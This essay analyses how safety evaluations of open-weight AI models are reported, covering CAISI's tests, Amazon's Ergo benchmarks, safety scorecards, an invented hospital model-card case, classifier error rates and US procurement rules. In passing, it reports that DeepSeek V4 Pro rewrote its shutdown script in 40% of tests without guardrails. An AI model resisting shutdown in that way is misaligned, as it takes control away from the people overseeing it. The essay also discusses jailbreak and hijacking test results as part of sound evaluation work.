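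How such tests are set up also affects what a comparison means. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally in 2025 instead of using the company's service. For the 2026 security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the closed American models with their usual hosted protections on. This comparison is fair for a business choosing between a download and a hosted service, but it is a poor test of whose safety training is better because only the American models had those protections. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

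### National rivalry as a frame

The 2025 press release quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who concluded from the evaluation that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. A French hospital could learn nothing from the results about a model from Mistral, which is also foreign to the United States.

A developer's country is relevant to some risks. *Red Lines* points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and argues that wide use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads its views. It mentions the counterargument that a model running on a company's own computers does not send data to China, but argues that the model's political slant and vulnerability to hijacking remain in the weights. Evaluators can measure both. They can also test whether refusals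 survive fine-tuning, and knowing the developer's country is no substitute for those tests.

#### Amazon's Ergo

American companies now use nationality to sell open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business said customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider. Amazon's announcement (2026) reports results for seven coding benchmarks and ranks Ergo first on each among "U.S. open-weights models".

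The claim matches Amazon's figures, but the qualifier "U.S." excludes the strongest competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon's own table includes Kimi, so readers can compare it directly with Amazon's model.

| Benchmarks in Amazon's table | Ergo scores higher | Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Three internal coding tests | 3 | 0 |
| Four public coding tests | 1 | 3 |
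| Five public tests of science, machine learning and office work | 0 | 5 |

Ergo beats Kimi on every test that Amazon built and on one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its internal tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training. That is an advantage over public tests, whose questions can leak into training data, but outsiders can't check the questions or find out whether Amazon tried others. Ergo also leads the other American open-weight models on four of the five tests outside coding. On the fifth, a test of professional work called GDPval-AA, it scored 86.2, behind Inkling 2 Small (88.4) and Muse Spark Open (86.3).

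None of the 12 benchmarks in the table measures safety. Amazon may still have tested for it, since safety results normally go in a model card. TrustList's *Ergo*, a directory entry, confirms that Amazon published one on Hugging Face the same day. But a journalist working from the table would have no safety result to report, and a reader could easily assume that an American model is the safe choice. Amazon could prevent this by putting one safety test result beside the coding scores, ideally for a modified copy of the model.

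Amazon is right to call Ergo "open-weights" and not "open-source", since TrustList notes that the licence is Amazon's own rather than a standard open-source one. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) tells businesses that the model involves trade-offs in performance and licensing. The promise that open weights put customers "in control of their AI" needs more qualification. Even the smallest version is a 626-gigabyte download, so many customers will have to rent Ergo from Amazon or another host, and those who can run it themselves still have to follow the licence.

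### What scorecards add and leave out

A scorecard is meant to spare readers from comparing long documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. Grading every company on the same questions makes it harder for each to choose the tests that suit it, and can embarrass a company that publishes nothing. Journalists and legislators can understand a grade immediately, unlike most model cards.

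But a company's grade is weak evidence about any particular model it releases. A company may run a hosted service with good guardrails and publish weights that behave much worse without them, as V4 Pro did in the shutdown test. It may also release models of very different quality under one safety policy.

Even a grade for a single model can hide what matters. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 would be hard to combine into one mark.

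| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | It refused most of them, even with a jailbreak |
| Ten tasks that involved developing a working software attack | It never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | It answered more often than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models |

A business that wants an agent to read its email would care most about the first row, and a security agency would care most about the third. An average of all four rows would help neither. CAISI called the overall picture "mixed", which is vague but less misleading than a single grade of C. It also warned that it had tested misuse only through prompts, so the results are a lower bound on the risk of misuse. A scorecard built from them should include the same warning.

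An index would be more useful for open-weight releases if it graded the exact version that people can download and reported results for unmodified and modified copies separately. It could also distinguish poor published results from no published results. Many readers will treat both as a low grade, even though poor results give outsiders information they can use.

### What readers come to believe

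The headlines about V4 Pro don't show what readers believed afterwards. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to read either "AI model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of tests" or "AI model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of tests without guardrails, 12% with them". They would then ask people how often they think the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, and whether the government should restrict downloads. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second favoured restrictions, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Results for the general public might not apply to officials, who have more time to read and advisers to ask.

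Pollsters face the same problem with wording. "Should companies let anyone download powerful AI?" and "Should independent researchers be able to inspect powerful AI?" could both describe the release of a model's weights, but they would probably get different answers. Many respondents also won't know that downloading a model is different from using a chat website. If pollsters don't explain this, their results will partly measure what people think of AI companies in general. Anyone who cites a poll on open models should quote the question.

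### Does communication exaggerate risk or play it down?

Supporters of open models complain that coverage exaggerates the models' dangers. Two of the three headlines about the 40% figure did so, as did the executive summary of *Red Lines*, by keeping the alarming number and dropping a condition. Besides creating unfair publicity, exaggeration may lead officials to restrict models that pose little danger, and people who discover that one warning was inflated may ignore the next.

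People worried about open models complain that developers promote what their models can do while many publish no safety results, and the evidence supports them. For example, Thinking Machines said that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk but gave no scores.

Both complaints are justified, but they mostly apply to different writers. In these cases, developers' publicity tends to omit the risks, and headlines tend to pick the most frightening figure. These few examples can't establish which error is more common. A writer can make either error without bad intentions, by leaving out whether a figure applies with or without guardrails. Someone who uses DeepSeek's website will overestimate the danger if a writer omits "without guardrails" from the 40%, and someone who downloads the weights will underestimate it if a writer omits "with guardrails" from the 12%.

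Governments are under pressure to publish faster, which could make their assessments less reliable. *Red Lines* recommends that the US Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model. Earlier warnings would help, especially when weights spread immediately, but three days leave little time for tailored attacks or for checking whether the model recognised the tests. The department could publish a provisional result with an expiry date, after which readers should check for an update before quoting it.

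Developers are best placed to prevent these errors because they write the first version. They can put each number in the same sentence as its test condition, so that a hurried writer is likely to copy both. They can also publish a short statement for people who will never open the model card. The following example is for Larkspur-8B, and all its figures are invented.

> **Larkspur-8B version 1.2: a summary for the public**
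>
> Larkspur-8B is an open-weight language model. Anyone can download and change it, and we cannot recall it. In November 2026 we tested the model without filters on 200 requests for help with fraud. It helped with 8 of them (4%), and with 62 (31%) when we presented the requests as fiction. After we fine-tuned it on harmless data for 40 minutes, it helped with 142 of the 200 direct requests (71%). The most popular existing model of similar size helped with 139 after the same fine-tuning, so we expect this release to add little to what fraudsters can already do. The model runs on one graphics processor, so a small law firm or clinic can use it without sending confidential records to another company, and researchers can repeat our tests. We have not tested it in languages other than English, in long conversations or with a web browser. We have also not tried fine-tuning it specifically to remove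 its safeguards, which could produce worse results. We cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

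## What buyers and deployers need to know

The public summary of Larkspur-8B, the invented model from earlier sections, would tell most newspaper readers enough. But a hospital that wants to use the model with patients must work out which of the developer's results will still hold on its own computers.

An organisation can pay for the developer's hosted service, rent a copy of the model from a cloud company, or download the weights and run them itself. This choice determines who does the safety work.

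| Task | Developer's hosted service | Copy rented from a cloud company | Weights on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The developer runs them | The cloud company may offer filters, but the buyer may have to switch them on | The buyer chooses, installs and tests them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for abuse across all customers | The contract should say who does it | Only the buyer can do it |
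| Updates | The developer makes them, sometimes without notice | The cloud company decides which versions to offer | The buyer has to notice a new version, test it and install it |
| Incidents | The developer can change the service for everyone | The two companies need to agree on their roles in advance | The buyer has to find the cause and fix it |
| Confidential records | The developer receives them | The cloud company receives them | They stay with the buyer |

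Privacy is a good reason for a buyer to run the weights itself (the last column), but it then takes on the other four jobs too. An organisation with nobody to do them would probably be safer with a hosted service. One advantage of running the weights is that earlier test results still apply unless the buyer has changed the model.

### Why a hosted score can mislead

In a service that filters answers, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter misses it:

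*service's failure rate = model's failure rate × share of failures the filter misses*

Larkspur's website helps with 1% of fraud requests because its model helps with 4% and its filter misses a quarter of those. Suppose a rival's website also helps with 1%, but its model helps with 20% and its filter misses only one in twenty of those. The two services would look the same to a buyer comparing them, but the rival's downloaded weights, which come without the filter, would help with fraud requests five times as often as Larkspur's.

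When a hosted model has a very good filter, its safety score is almost useless as a guide to the safety of the weights alone. For example, Concordia AI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro much less safe without guardrails. Le Monde Informatique presented the results as a concern for companies that prefer to host their own models.

An agent needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, permissions and memory. Quasa's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Safety Depends on the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a study called AgentS4D, which tested 328 risky cases on every combination of five models and four harnesses (6,560 runs). Quasa advises buyers to assess the model and harness together. This advice also applies to hosted models, because a customer who connects one to its own email system creates a combination that the developer may never have tested.

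### A hospital reads a model card

Suppose a hospital receives 40,000 patient messages a year, about 2,000 of which describe symptoms that need urgent care. It wants a model to draft replies for nurses to check. It does not want to send the messages to another company, so it considers downloading Larkspur-8B and fine-tuning it on 10,000 old replies. The developer has tested the model on 300 messages about urgent symptoms and counted the replies that failed to recommend urgent care. All the figures are invented.

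| Entry on the card | How far the hospital can rely on it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service: 6 failures in 300 (2%) | Not at all, because the download lacks the service's filter | Ignores the figure |
| Released weights without filters: 21 failures in 300 (7%) | A fair estimate for an unmodified copy, if its patients write similar messages | Repeats the test after fine-tuning, using its own patients' messages |
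| Help with fraud rose from 4% to 71% after harmless fine-tuning | A strong warning about any fine-tuning | Repeats the refusal tests and lets only nurses use the model |
| Help with fraud was 26% in Spanish | A warning that other safety training may also be weaker in Spanish | Sends Spanish messages straight to a nurse until it has tested them |
| The model runs on one graphics processor | Reliable for a single user | Checks the speed on a busy Monday morning |

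After fine-tuning, the model fails on 33 of the hospital's 300 test messages (11%). The hospital adds a filter that checks messages for urgent symptoms and passes any it flags to a nurse without a draft. Because the hospital used the first set of messages to design the filter, it tests the whole system on 300 new ones and finds no failures.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. When a test of *n* cases produces no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about

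*3 ÷ n*

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 300 messages it is 1%, or up to 20 mishandled urgent messages a year. A test of 3,000 messages without a failure would lower the limit to two a year. Until the hospital has such a result, it should have nurses read every incoming message as well as every draft, since a nurse who sees only a fluent reply can easily miss what it left out.

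The hospital could base its filter on one of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check content against a written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the smaller model matches the larger one on one moderation test and does slightly better on another, so the hospital may not need the more expensive hardware. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Neither moderation test covers urgent symptoms, so the hospital would still have to measure how well the filter handles them.

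Testing can't answer every question. The hospital should ask the developer:

- Did the training data include patient records?
- Which safety tests did you run but leave off the card?
- Does your website use the same weights as the download, and what instructions does it add?
- How will you announce a serious flaw in version 1.2, and for how long will you keep correcting its card?

The developer has no contract with the hospital and might not reply, and the EU's open-source exemption may mean it doesn't have to. The hospital can still prepare for a flaw by having someone check the model card every week, keeping the previous version ready, and deciding in advance what would make it switch the system off.

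### How published error rates help set a threshold

A buyer of any filter has to decide how suspicious something must look before a person reviews it. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November for its child sexual abuse image classifier helps with this decision. The classifier is not open-weight. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations through its API, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Applicants must also be able to review flagged images and report them to the US clearing house for such material, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit whose free safety software connects to the classifier.

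A classifier of this kind estimates how likely an image is to be abusive, and the platform flags every image that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform receives a million images a month, of which 100 are abusive.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images found | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Innocent images flagged | About 1,000 (0.1%) | About 100 (0.01%) |
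| Images for staff to review | About 1,090 | About 170 |
| Share of flagged images that are abusive | 8% | 41% |

The last row shows the classifier's precision. If the developer had measured it on a test set where half the images were abusive, it would have been above 99% at either threshold. Precision is much lower on the platform because innocent images far outnumber abusive ones. ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains this difference between test sets and real traffic. Without that explanation, a platform might not expect the lower precision and might hire two reviewers when it needs ten.

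The low threshold finds 20 more abusive images and requires 920 more reviews. Many platforms would consider that worthwhile, but they need to know both error rates to decide.

OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flagged image would be almost twice as likely to be abusive. Newsroom America also reports results from three early users. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, and SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These three figures can't be ranked against each other because the first is precision at a strict threshold, the second depends partly on a company's rules for bans, and the third is the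 share of abusive material found.

The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A platform can respond by lowering its threshold for all images and paying for more reviewers, or by adding a second tool. According to ROOST, OpenAI also disclosed weaker results for the youngest children and had not tested video, so the figures may not apply to video platforms.

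Rodriguez and colleagues point out that makers of other classifiers don't publish model cards, so a buyer who sees the 61.3% and chooses a competitor can't tell whether its classifier is better. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) had called for such cards in April. ROOST, which employs two of its writers, repeats the article's phrase "tragedy of first movers" to describe how difficult tests and legal constraints discourage anyone from publishing first. Buyers make the problem worse if they punish the one company that reports a weakness. ROOST's software counters this a little by including a space for a model card beside every outside classifier, even if the space is empty.

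### How organisations choose open models

Most buyers may care mainly about price and performance, and the adoption data are consistent with that. Stanford HAI explains that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though they were not the best at everything. Lambert and Brand put more weight on performance, arguing that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption because users tend to pick the best model available. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on a public leaderboard in December 2024, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads the following summer. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

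Cost must matter too, since about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, even though the best models are much larger.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety documents affect which model buyers choose. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came with an unusually thorough safety study, reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target. DeepSeek V3.2, whose developer published no safety results at launch, fell well below its target. OpenAI's fame is a simpler explanation for this difference than its documentation, and Lambert and Brand suggest that the result reflects the popularity of American models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did about as well as gpt-oss. In the audit by Chae and colleagues, better-documented models also had no clear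 lead in downloads.

Download counts are least informative about the buyers most likely to read a safety report. A bank that downloads a model once for 50,000 employees adds one to the count, while an automated program that downloads a small model every night adds hundreds a year. Researchers would learn more by asking purchasing teams which documents they requested and whether a safety result had ever made them reject a model.

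### What procurement rules could change

Large buyers can make documentation a condition of sale. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to add new terms to their contracts for language models and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). The principles concern truthfulness and political neutrality, but the documents agencies must request are also useful for judging other risks.

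The cards should summarise the model's training, identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Agencies must also request an acceptable use policy, user guidance and a way for users to report bad outputs. They may ask for more, including details of evaluations and third-party changes, according to ExecutiveGov. The contract terms also allow termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. In May 2026 the US Department of Energy issued guidance implementing the memo, which made documentation standards mandatory throughout the department (DOE, 2026).

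These rules fit open-weight models imperfectly. An agency that downloads free weights has no vendor to question and no contract to terminate. If it hires a contractor to run the model, the contractor may know little more than the public does. OMB accepts, in a passage quoted by GovExec (2025), that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information. A vendor could also meet the minimum with general benchmark scores and never test the model without filters or after fine-tuning.

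Agencies have room to ask better questions. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes OMB as saying that requests can cover risk management "at the model, system, and/or application level". For an open-weight model, an agency needs results for at least the first two, because the filters belong to the system and the contractor may have changed the weights. A suitable contract term might read:

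> The supplier will report safety results for the exact version it delivers, including any fine-tuning, with and without the filters it provides. It will name the base model and tell the buyer within three days of learning about a serious flaw in either model. It will publish the results, except for details that would help an attacker.

A term like this could also make testing worthwhile for a developer. In the earlier example, a $50,000 safety test of Larkspur-8B brought its developer only $10,000 in extra business. If a group of hospitals offered a support contract worth $60,000 in profit on condition that the developer published the test results, the developer would gain $20,000 overall, and the model's other users could read the results for free.

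Buyers who care only about price would still ignore the results. A public body can prevent this in its own purchases by setting a minimum safety standard before it compares bids and treating a missing result as a failure to meet it. It should ask for less evidence about a spelling assistant than about a hospital system. According to Crowell & Moring, the federal rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends them. That may be too soon to tell whether such requirements change what developers publish.
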